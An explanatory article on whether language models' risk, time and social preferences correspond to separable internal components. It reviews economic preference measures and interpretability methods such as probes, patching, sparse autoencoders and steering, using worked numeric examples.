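# Do risk, time and social preferences correspond to separate components inside trained AI models?

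## What are these preferences, and what would make them separate inside a model?

Economic preferences are regularities in how someone chooses between options. Economists sort them by what is at stake. A person who turns down a fair bet for a smaller sure sum shows a risk attitude. A person who takes $60 today over $100 next month shows a time preference. A person who shares a windfall with a stranger shows a social preference, which covers altruism, fairness and reciprocity. Experimenters have measured these preferences in people for decades, mostly with small sums of money and simple questions.

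Over the past few years, economists have put the same questions to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They rely on revealed preference, the idea that if choices are consistent enough, an observer can infer a utility function from them. A utility function scores every option so that the chooser always takes the one with the highest score. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *What Do LLMs Want?*, while holding that the models do not actually want anything. In this thin sense, a preference is a pattern in choices that a formula with one or two adjustable numbers can summarise, and a model can have one without feeling anything.

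As research subjects, models differ from people mainly in how much of their inner workings a researcher can examine. With a copy of a model, a researcher can record every number it computes while producing an answer, change some of those numbers, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can therefore investigate whether the number that summarises a model's patience corresponds to an identifiable part of the model, and whether that part is distinct from the one behind its caution or its generosity. This work requires open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Most of the evidence comes from models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, and findings about them may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

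### Risk and time

An experimenter can measure a person's risk attitude by offering repeated choices between a sure amount of money, which rises each time, and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Economists call the amount at which the person switches from the flip to the sure money the certainty equivalent. The flip's expected value, its average payoff over many flips, is $50. Someone who switches at $50 is risk-neutral, someone who switches at a lower amount is risk-averse, and someone who holds out for more is risk-seeking.

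In the usual model, this comes from the curve of the utility function. If utility is the square root of money, the flip gives a half chance of √100 = 10 and a half chance of 0, so its expected utility is 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so this chooser would give up $25 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty. If utility is instead the square of money, the same flip is worth about $71.

For time preference the choice is between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and the most common formula is the hyperbolic one:

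V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D the delay in days, V what the delayed amount is worth to the chooser now, and k the discount rate. At k = 0.013 a day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/1.39, or about $72. At k = 0.005, it is worth about $87. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of about 0.013 for human comparison subjects and less than 0.005 for the language models questioned.

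A hyperbolic discounter can reverse a choice just because both payments are delayed by the same amount. At k = 0.013, she takes $75 today over $100 in 30 days. If both payments come a year later, the $75 is worth about $13 to her now and the $100 about $16, so she prefers the $100. Someone who discounts by a constant percentage per day (exponential discounting) never reverses a choice this way.

Experimenters usually estimate k with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a set of 27 such choices. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* lists three of the items. In one, the choice is between $19 today and $25 after 53 days. In the other two, waiting 62 days turns $40 into $55, and waiting 61 days turns $55 into $75. Someone with k = 0.006 is indifferent in all three. Someone with k = 0.013 values the $25 at $14.80 and takes the $19, while someone with k = 0.005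 values it at $19.76 and waits. Inconsistent answers within such a group make the estimate of k unreliable, so experimenters discard respondents whose consistency is below 80 percent. When the answers are consistent, k seems to measure a real characteristic of people. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), the addicts' rates averaged twice those of the controls.

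### Fairness, altruism and reciprocity

Social preferences involve other people, so economists measure them with games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum between herself and another player, who must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse it, in which case both get nothing. In the trust game, one player sends some of her money to a second player. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone equally. In one version with four players, every dollar paid in returns 40 cents to each of them, so a player who contributes a dollar loses 60 cents while the group as a whole gains 60 cents.

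A purely selfish dictator keeps everything, and a selfish responder in the ultimatum game accepts any offer above zero. People do neither with much regularity. The best-known attempt to capture what they do is by Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players, their utility function is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

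At most one of the two gaps can be above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and that α is at least as large as β, since people mind being behind more than being ahead.

When a dictator with $100 gives away a dollar, she loses that dollar but narrows her lead by two dollars, which is worth 2β to her. If β is above 0.5, she gains from each dollar she gives until the split is even. Beyond that point she would fall behind, which would lower her utility through α as well, so she gives exactly half. If β is below 0.5, she gives nothing. With β = 0.6, her utility is 40 if she keeps the whole $100 and 50 if she splits it evenly. With β = 0.4, these utilities are 60 and 50.

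In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, another 20 percent gave half, and the remaining 60 percent gave something in between, which the straight-line formula rules out. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and propose changing the formula so that the dislike of being ahead grows faster as the lead widens.

The dictator game doesn't measure α, because a dictator never has to end up with less than the other player. In the ultimatum game, α affects whether the responder accepts an offer. A responder with α = 1 who is offered $20 out of $100 gets a utility of 20 − 60 = −40 from accepting and 0 from refusing, so she refuses. She would refuse any offer below about $33. Measuring "fairness" therefore takes two numbers and two games.

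Altruism is simpler. An altruist puts a positive weight on the other person's payoff, whatever that person has done:

U = own payoff + θ × other's payoff, with θ above zero

Reciprocity uses the same expression but lets θ depend on how the partner acted earlier, so that it is positive after a kind act and negative after an unkind one. Accepting the $20 offer yields 20 + 80θ and refusing it yields 0, so a chooser refuses only if θ has dropped below −0.25. An altruist never refuses, because refusing takes money from both players. Altruism can therefore explain giving in the dictator game but not rejections in the ultimatum game.

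It also follows that a single dictator game cannot measure reciprocity, because the experimenter has to hold the payoffs fixed and vary what the partner did. Fehr and Schmidt describe a 1995 experiment by Blount in which responders faced unequal offers from either the proposer or a random device. Some refused in both conditions, which suggests a dislike of inequality as such. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the split. Other experiments from the 1990s found no such effect of intentions, so it is uncertain how large the reciprocal part is in people. By definition, a component for reciprocity inside a model has to use a record of the partner's behaviour, which a component for altruism could work without.

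### Why a good description need not name a mechanism

Economists built these formulas to fit choices, and a good fit leaves open what produces the choices.

One mechanism can produce several regularities in behavior. Fehr and Schmidt set out to show that a single dislike of unequal outcomes explains generous ultimatum offers, the refusal of stingy ones, and a contrast in public goods games. In the experiments they gathered, 73 percent of players contributed nothing in the final round without punishment, whereas roughly 80 percent contributed fully when players could pay to punish free riders. Uncertainty can also produce behavior that looks like impatience. Suppose someone with no impatience and no aversion to risk is promised $100 in 30 days and believes there is a 72 percent chance that the promise will be kept. She values it at $72, as does the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.013. An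 economist who saw only that choice would record a time preference, although it reflects only her doubt that she will be paid.

Several mechanisms can also produce the same regularity. Fehr and Schmidt describe their model as "silent as to why" α and β are positive. A responder who refuses $20 may dislike the gap itself or want to punish the proposer, and the fitted α would be the same either way.

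Language models' choices have more candidate causes. Cook and colleagues had a range of open-weight models play the dictator and found that most offered close to half, though Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing. Offers near half could come from a concern for equality, from a tendency to give answers that look good, which models can pick up when developers train them on human ratings, or from recall of published economics. One rationale that Microsoft's Phi 4 generated for an offer of 40 percent was that players commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That reason makes sense in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, where a refusal costs the dictator nothing. A model's stated rationale is weak evidence about what caused its choice, but this one is enough to show that aversion to inequality was not the only possible explanation.

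The fitted numbers also need careful interpretation. Cook and colleagues reported the logarithm of the weight on being ahead (their α, which is β in the 1999 paper). The weight itself is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit. Fehr and Schmidt had excluded values of 1 or more as implausible, because such a chooser would throw away a dollar just to shrink her lead. These models might do that, but the dictator game doesn't test it, and the formula summarises the offers well either way.

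### What happens inside a language model

To look for the mechanism, we have to look at the model's computation. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. From the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each entry as the possible next token. A standard formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

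An economic choice can fit into one such step. The prompt describes option A ($19 now) and option B ($25 in 53 days) and asks for a single letter. The gap between the logits of "A" and "B" then determines their relative odds. With a gap of 0, the two are equally likely. A gap of 1 makes the odds about 73 to 27, and a gap of 2 about 88 to 12; each further unit multiplies the odds by e, or roughly 2.7. Interpretability researchers like forced choices for two reasons. The decision falls on one token, which they can line up across prompts, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out. The logit gap also shows how strongly the model leans toward an option, whereas a single answer shows only which option it chose.

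A model turns its input into logits through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, the 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied, has 36. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, which lets "in 53 days" affect the final letter. A second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's vector separately. Each step reads the vector and adds to it without overwriting it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the last token's activation into logits.

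An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Much of the research rests on the hope that some directions have a meaning, so that activations further along one of them go with, for example, more patient choices. In a two-dimensional example, an activation is (3, 4) and patience lies along (1, 0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a patience reading of 3. Adding the patience direction twice changes the activation to (5, 4) and raises the patience reading to 5. If caution about risk lies along (0, 1), its reading stays at 4. If it lies along (0.6, 0.8), its reading rises from 5 to 6.2, because that direction partly overlaps with the patience direction.

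Directions at right angles avoid that problem, but they don't guarantee that the preferences stay separate in the model's behaviour, since later layers can combine the two readings in ways this arithmetic leaves out. The component that matters might also be something other than a single direction, such as a subspace made up of several directions, one attention layer, or some set of these.

### Four tests of separateness

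"Separate" can mean several things, and the evidence for claims about models' preferences often supports different senses of the word. Four tests, ordered from easiest to hardest, distinguish these senses.

The weakest test is whether a researcher can read the category from the activations, usually by training a probe, a simple classifier, on them. In Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could tell short-term from long-term content with 99.2 percent accuracy at the best layer. From many of the same layers, they could also recover with about 95 percent accuracy how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, which has nothing to do with patience. The directions for the two were at right angles. A high score shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but not whether the model uses it when it chooses. The information may not concern an attitude at all, since any model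 that reads competently has to register the difference between "6 months" and "10 years", however patient its choices are.

The second test is causal and asks whether intervening on the component changes the model's choice. Researchers can copy in an activation from another prompt (activation patching) or add a direction to the activations while the model runs (steering). Suppose one prompt leads to a patient choice and another to an impatient one. If copying the component's activation from the first run into the second makes the second choice patient, the component is sufficient for the change. If overwriting that activation in the first run removes the patient choice, the component is necessary. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance when the model computes the same quantity in two places.

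Something that passes both of these tests can be used to change a preference. The third test is whether intervening on it leaves the other categories roughly where they were. The natural design is a grid with one row for each intervention and one column for each kind of choice. If the components are separable, each intervention will have a large effect on its own category and small effects on the others. How small is small enough is a judgement, but it helps to compare these effects with those of a random intervention of the same strength, because a large enough disturbance shifts many behaviours at once.

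Each column also has to measure the preference it is labelled with. For example, the measured discount rate k depends on the curvature of the utility function, so it can change when only risk attitude has changed. Reciprocity needs particular care. An intervention that makes a model more generous after both kind and unkind treatment raises its altruism without changing its reciprocity, but if we used only a trust game, we would see the model send back more money and could mistake that for greater reciprocity.

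The last test is whether the effect carries over to tasks that weren't used to find the component. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt proposed a similar test for people, which estimates each person's α and β from one game and then checks whether they predict what the same person does in another. If a patience component is found in a model using questions about money, it should also shift the model's choices about medical treatment, or the plans it writes when it isn't given options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list their reliance on one financial task and one model among the limits of their work. A component tested on only one task may encode something much narrower than patience, such as a tendency to choose option B in two-option questions about investments.

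## How do researchers find a preference inside a model?

Researchers usually start by comparing the model's activations on two sets of prompts, such as one that should make it more willing to take risks and one that should make it less willing. They then change the activations themselves to test whether the model's choices change too. The techniques for these steps support different conclusions, which this section illustrates by applying them all to one invented example.

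Suppose a model chooses between $45 for sure (option A) and a coin flip for $100 or nothing (option B). Its lean toward the flip is the logit of "B" minus the logit of "A". When the prompt begins "You are a cautious decision maker", the lean is −1 and the model picks the flip 27 percent of the time. When "bold" replaces "cautious", the lean is 1.5 and the model picks the flip 82 percent of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model's activations contain just two numbers.

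### Contrasting prompts

Linguists call two texts that differ in one targeted element a minimal pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the role of a dictator who was either "generous" or "selfish", and kept every other word the same. Any difference between the two activations then has to come from that word. A single pair could still reflect a quirk of the word or of the sum of money, so researchers average over many pairs and subtract:

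v = mean activation on bold prompts − mean activation on cautious prompts

If the mean is (5, 6) for the bold prompts and (2, 2) for the cautious ones, the mean-difference vector v is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is (0.6, 0.8). The reading along that unit vector is 7.8 for the average bold prompt and 2.8 for the average cautious one.

The subtraction keeps every average difference, including unintended ones. The word "bold" may also suggest confidence or haste, in which case v contains some of each. Careful wording reduces this problem but can't always remove it. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to separate warmth from sycophancy. Some of the texts written to show only one trait showed both, and almost none of the examples were warm without being sycophantic.

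The choice of contrast also matters for risk. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built one vector from lists of words associated with risk and with safety. It had little effect on how Google's Gemma 2 chose between gambles, so a vector that captures language about risk does not necessarily control risk-taking.

Researchers can compute a mean difference for any two sets of prompts, even sets sorted at random, so the resulting vector is only a candidate until a further test supports it.

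### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a label from the activation h by weighting each of its numbers and adding the results:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here the label y is 1 for bold prompts and 0 for cautious ones. Training picks the weights w and the constant b that make the squared errors small, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression):

minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred prompts can fit their labels by chance, and only its accuracy on new prompts counts.

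The probe's weights also define a direction, which can differ from v because the probe gives less weight to noisy numbers. Suppose the first number in the activation also varies with the size of the prizes, so that its variance within each group of prompts is 9, while the second number's is 1. If the two vary independently and λ is tiny, each weight is proportional to the gap in means divided by the variance, or 3/9 and 4/1. The resulting direction is about (0.08, 1.00), which nearly ignores the first number. This direction separates the prompts well, but if the model's choice depends mainly on the first number, pushing activations along it will barely affect the choice.

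A probe that predicts a preference well shows that the model contains information about it, but the model's choices may not depend on that information. Yap (2026) trained a probe that predicted risk attitude well, but steering the model along the probe's direction didn't make it act more boldly (*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*). *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that directions that were good at detecting personality traits controlled them only in some contexts.

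The source of the labels also matters. The labels in the example describe the prompt, so the probe might detect only the word "bold". Zhu and colleagues instead had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles, used those choices to estimate each gamble's attractiveness to the model, and fitted weights that predicted this attractiveness from the activations. Such a probe is based on the model's own choices, but it still establishes only a correlation.

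### Activation patching

Patching replaces the correlation with an experiment. The researcher copies one component's activation from the bold run into the cautious run and measures the change in the lean:

effect = lean(cautious prompt, with a replaced by a′) − lean(cautious prompt)

where a is the component's own activation and a′ the copied one. Suppose the component is an attention step that adds a single number to the residual stream, 1 on the cautious prompt and 4 on the bold one. Copying in the 4 raises the lean from −1 to 1. The whole gap between the prompts is 2.5, so this component accounts for 2 of the 2.5 units and is sufficient for most of the change.

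To test whether a component is necessary, she copies in the other direction, from the cautious run into the bold one. The two directions can give quite different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose two components detect boldness and either one alone is enough to make the model gamble. Copying either into the cautious run changes the choice, but overwriting either in the bold run does not, because the other still works. If the model instead gambles only when both are active, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. A researcher who patches one component at a time, in only one direction, can therefore miss half or all of the mechanism.

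Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of redundancy in backup heads, parts of an attention step that take over when a researcher disables the part that normally does the job. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. If that happened in the example, overwriting the attention step in the bold run would lower the lean by much less than 2, and the component would look less important than it normally is.

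A positive result also identifies only components that respond to what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", patching from the same sentence in Italian finds where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark. In the gambling example, swapping "bold" for "cautious" will find components that respond to an assigned role, and changing the prize from $100 to $60 will find components that register amounts. Neither experiment alone identifies the component that weighs uncertainty against money, which may be the same for both roles and both prizes.

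Patching is also slow, because every component needs its own run of the model for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient, which says how fast the lean changes as each activation changes:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × slope of the lean with respect to a

One backward pass through the model produces the slopes for all components at once. The approximation assumes that the slope stays constant from a to a′. Suppose the lean in the example is actually 2√a − 3, where a is the number the attention step adds. At a = 1 the slope is 1, so the estimate is (4 − 1) × 1 = 3. The true effect is 2, and the estimate for this one component is larger than the entire gap between the prompts.

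Such errors occur in real models. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large as those effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that control robots. In one of these models, the estimates did not correlate significantly with the exact effects (r = 0.089).

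The usual remedy is to screen components with gradients and confirm the results with patching. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this for time preference, ranking all the attention and MLP steps by a gradient method and patching them on a separate set of prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes measuring a few components exactly and using the errors in their gradient scores to correct the rest. A gradient score is best treated as tentative until it has been checked with patching.

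### Sparse autoencoders

The techniques so far look for something the researcher has specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder begins with a large vocabulary of directions learned from ordinary text, and the researcher then asks which of them are involved. It scores every item in its dictionary against the activation, sets negative scores to zero, keeps a few of the largest (in the common "top-k" design), and rebuilds the activation from those:

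z = TopK(ReLU(W(h − c)))

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Here W is a learned matrix, c is a learned constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts all of these so that ĥ comes close to h. Most of Yap's dictionaries had 16,384 features for activations of 2,048 numbers, and only 64 features were active at a time.

Suppose the dictionary for the invented model contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The change from cautious to bold, (3, 4), could be 3 units of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third. The limit on active features favours using the third alone. If the researcher finds that the third feature is also active on texts about betting and daring, she may label it "willingness to gamble".

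To find relevant features in a real dictionary, Zhang and colleagues multiply the difference between the two activations, δ, by each feature's direction:

score of feature i = δ·dᵢ

Only the third feature changed in the example, but the three scores are 3, 4 and 5. The score measures how well a feature's direction lines up with the contrast, so features that overlap with the right one also score well. Zhang and colleagues keep a feature only if it is active in all nine differently worded pairs of prompts, ranks near the top of its layer each time, and always has the same sign. They select the best 2,048 of more than eight million features. They then use patching, which replaces the values of the selected features with those from the other prompt.

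When this works, the researcher has a list of features that together change the choice, and she can inspect each one. The labels are her interpretation of the texts or output words associated with each feature. The rebuilt activation is only approximate, and the method misses anything the dictionary doesn't capture. A different dictionary for the same model might divide the same activations into different features.

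### Steering

Patching needs a second prompt to copy from, whereas steering works on any prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The vector can be a mean difference, the weights of a probe, or a sum of feature directions, each weighted by how much that feature changed between the prompts. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction.

Suppose a neutral prompt, with no assigned role, gives the invented model the activation (4, 3) and a lean of 0. The reading along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) is 4.8. With α = 2, the activation becomes (5.2, 4.6) and the reading rises to 6.8. If later layers add half a unit of lean for each unit the reading rises, the lean becomes 1 and the model takes the flip 73 percent of the time. With α = −2, it takes the flip 27 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues subtract the probability under negative steering from the probability under positive steering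 and average the differences over several gambles. For this gamble the difference is 0.46.

A smooth response in both directions is good evidence that the vector can control the choice, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction without steering. One reason is that a large push can move the activations outside their normal range. The average activations for cautious and bold prompts are 5 units apart, so a push of 2 stays within that range, whereas a push of 50 would not. Yap's strongest push with one vector was almost 13 times the typical size of the activations. Behaviour under such a push may be poor evidence of how the model normally decides.

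### Measuring the effects on other preferences

Once researchers have a vector for each preference, they can fill in the grid of interventions and choices. The table shows an example with invented results. Changes are in standard deviations of each behaviour, because percentage points of gambling and dollars of giving aren't comparable.

| Steering vector | Change in risk-taking | Change in patience | Change in giving | On-target effect ÷ largest off-target effect |
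|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | **0.90** | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3.0 |
| Time | 0.50 | **0.40** | 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 |
| Giving | −0.10 | 0.20 | **0.80** | 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.0 |

Yap calls the last column the specificity ratio and ignores minus signs when computing it. A ratio below 1 means that the vector changes some other behaviour more than the one it is meant to change. The time vector has a ratio below 1, and using it to make a model more patient would also make the model gamble more. The giving vector is fairly specific.

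The ratio can mislead because it ignores the size of the effects. Effects of 0.06 and 0.02 also give a ratio of 3, though both could be noise. The ratio also depends on which behaviours the researcher measures, and adding more can lower it but never raise it. If the risk vector also shifted the confidence of the model's prose by 1.2, including that behaviour would lower the vector's ratio from 3.0 to 0.75. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports a grid of 67 behaviours for three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, in which steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. A grid with only three economic columns can show that risk, time and giving are separate from each other, but not that any of them is separate from the model's other behaviours.

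Columns can also depend on the same behavior. Yap scored autonomy by whether the model never asked the user for help, and deference by whether it ever did. Any change in one score is matched by an equal and opposite change in the other, so the ratio for either could never be above 1, regardless of the model's internal structure.

Even when measured fairly, a low ratio is primarily evidence of a flaw in the vector. The "bold" prompts may also have suggested haste, in which case a cleaner risk vector might leave patience unchanged. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that two methods aimed at the same behaviour in one model had side effects on different behaviours, and changed one of these in opposite directions. The case that two preferences share a mechanism is stronger when vectors built in several ways all have the same side effect. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering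 Break Your Model?* that intended effects and side effects generally grow together. A weak vector can therefore look specific because it does very little, and a fair comparison sets each α so that the on-target effects are about equal.

### Why angles between vectors aren't enough

Right angles between vectors are neither necessary nor sufficient for the vectors to stand for independent preferences. Researchers may still rely on angles because computing one takes almost no time, while filling in the table takes thousands of model runs. *PERSONA* (2026), for example, checked whether its vectors were at right angles to verify that they stood for independent dimensions of personality.

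Let v₁ = (1, 0) be the risk vector and v₂ = (0, 1) the time vector. They are orthogonal. Suppose a later layer computes the model's lean toward gambling by reading the activation along

u = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71)

Adding either v₁ or v₂ changes this reading by the same amount, because u·v₁ = u·v₂ = 0.71. The two vectors are perpendicular but have the same effect on the choice, so a researcher who could see only the choice could not tell which one the model actually used for risk. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this problem in real models, where many different vectors produced the same behaviour.

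Conversely, two vectors can overlap heavily and still each change only its own behaviour. Suppose v₁ is still (1, 0) and the time vector is v₃ = (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones) is 0.8. Suppose also that later layers read risk-taking along (0.6, −0.8) and patience along (0, 1). Adding v₁ then changes risk-taking by 0.6 and patience by 0. Adding v₃ changes risk-taking by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 and patience by 0.6.

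The angle between two vectors doesn't account for how later layers use the activation, and because real layers are also nonlinear, it is an even weaker guide to behaviour. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity of two steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in their side effects. For some pairs, the two side effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarly, in the invented table, the risk vector lowers patience and the time vector raises risk-taking. No measure of similarity could predict both effects, because the angle from v₁ to v₂ is the same as the angle from v₂ to v₁.

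Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in size (one divided by the square root of 2,048). A near-right angle between the risk and time vectors is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents the two preferences separately. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) also proves that readings along orthogonal directions need not be independent from prompt to prompt. For instance, if all activations have length 1, an activation that reads 1 along the risk direction must read 0 along the time direction.

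Making vectors orthogonal may still help in practice. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that training vectors one at a time, adjusting each for the shifts caused by the earlier ones, made them nearly orthogonal and allowed independent control of five personality traits. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, orthogonalising made steering more robust but left some interference. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's behaviour to find out whether orthogonal vectors give independent control.

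### Controls

Some changes in the table could have nothing to do with preferences, so researchers compare them with controls. The simplest control is a random direction of equal length. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the median significant side effect. This control may be too easy because a random direction mostly points where activations hardly vary. For a harder control, Yang and colleagues shuffle the labels on the prompts, compute a mean difference as usual, and scale it to the same length. The resulting vector follows the natural variation in the activations but has no consistent meaning. For interventions on features, Zhang and colleagues' control is to patch an equal number of features chosen at random from the same list of candidates.

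When researchers search over many layers and strengths, the best of several hundred combinations will look good partly by luck. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the strength on the same prompts used for scoring may make a method look better than it is. It's safer to choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and report the effect on another.

A vector might also just make the model write larger numbers. The same vector could then be mistaken for generosity in a dictator game and for a taste for risk in a task that asks for a certainty equivalent. Zhang and colleagues test for this with three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. The answers are whole numbers but involve no sharing, so a vector for altruism should not change them.

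For questions with two options, the researcher has to ask each one in both orders. Suppose the lean toward the flip is 1.5 when the flip is option B and −0.5 when it is option A. The average, 0.5, is the preference, and the remaining 1.0 is a pull toward the letter B. A vector that only strengthens this pull by 1 would change the leans to 2.5 and −1.5, leaving their average at 0.5. A researcher who always listed the flip second would see only the rise from 1.5 to 2.5 and mistake the vector for a component for risk.

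The last control is for damage that steering does to the model. If steering is so strong that the model answers at random, a model that used to take the flip 20 percent of the time will take it about 50 percent of the time, which looks like a greater willingness to take risks. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of the same error in patching, where a patch that harms the model indiscriminately tends to weaken whichever answer the model favoured. Steering in both directions helps expose the problem. If α = 10 and α = −10 both bring the share of flips taken to 50 percent, the difference that Zhu and colleagues calculate is zero.

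Researchers can also examine the text itself. Yang and colleagues have another language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the question, and whether it expresses the intended concept. They combine the grades with a harmonic mean and set the result to zero if any grade is zero, so incoherent text scores zero even if it is about the right topic. Ong and colleagues first find the range of steering strengths at which the text stays coherent, then measure side effects only within that range.

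A one-letter answer can't be graded for fluency, so the useful check is how much probability the model still assigns to "A" and "B" together. Zhu and colleagues rescale those two probabilities so that they add up to one. This is a sensible way to compare options, but a rescaled share of 73 percent looks the same whether the two letters together had 98 percent of the probability or only 3 percent.

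## Are models' preferences stable enough to locate?

Searching for the component behind a preference assumes that the model has a consistent preference. If a model picks the safe option only when it is listed first, a vector built from its choices may capture little more than the order of the options. Researchers therefore check whether choices stay the same when they change something that shouldn't matter, such as order or wording, and whether the same preference appears in different tasks.

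Earlier evidence on whether models' preferences are stable is mixed. Cook and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who had language models divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and consumption. The models' choices were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's. Cook and colleagues also cite Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), who found that framing affected models' choices and that the models' aversion to losses depended on context.

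### Risk aversion in twelve models

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between pairs of financial portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns vary) of two portfolios and asked for "A" or "B". Seven models were open-weight, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main experiment, none of them reasoned before answering.

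Buchanan and Foster's analysis starts from the random utility model, which economists have used since the 1970s to explain why people sometimes answer the same question differently. In this model, a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the probability of each choice is given by the softmax of the utilities. A language model picks its next token by the same formula, with logits in place of utilities. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read an open-weight model's logits from a single run.

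The equivalence holds for any logits at all, so it doesn't show that a model has a stable utility function. That depends on whether the logits follow the contents of the portfolios in a regular way. Buchanan and Foster test this with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a positive β means aversion to risk. Suppose portfolio A has a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 15, and portfolio B has a return of 14 percent and a standard deviation of 40. A chooser with β = 0.003 values them at 7.1 and 8.6 and takes B. With β = 0.008 the values are 5.7 and −0.4, so she takes A. The switch comes at a β of about 0.004.

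All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. After Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of the options, the formula explained between 89 and 98 percent of the variance in the open-weight models' logit gaps. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower standard deviation. Eleven of the twelve were at least 95 percent transitive, meaning that if they ranked one portfolio above a second and the second above a third, they almost always ranked the first above the third. Claude 4.5 Haiku was 86 percent transitive. We would expect these results if each model had a single risk attitude.

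### Order, irrelevant options and wording

Buchanan and Foster also asked each model to choose between two identical portfolios, labeled A and B. A model whose valuations don't depend on labels would pick each letter half the time, a property they call reflexivity. Llama 3.1 8B came fairly close, with an average score equivalent to a 58–42 split. Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 31B put almost all of their probability on one letter.

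Buchanan and Foster's appendix suggests that this failure has economic consequences, although both letters lead to the same portfolio here and the body of their paper states that it has none. They showed the seven open-weight models pairs of different portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same letter both times, which means that position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 percent of those where the formula rated the two portfolios as equally good. Unfortunately, close comparisons reveal the most about a chooser's risk attitude.

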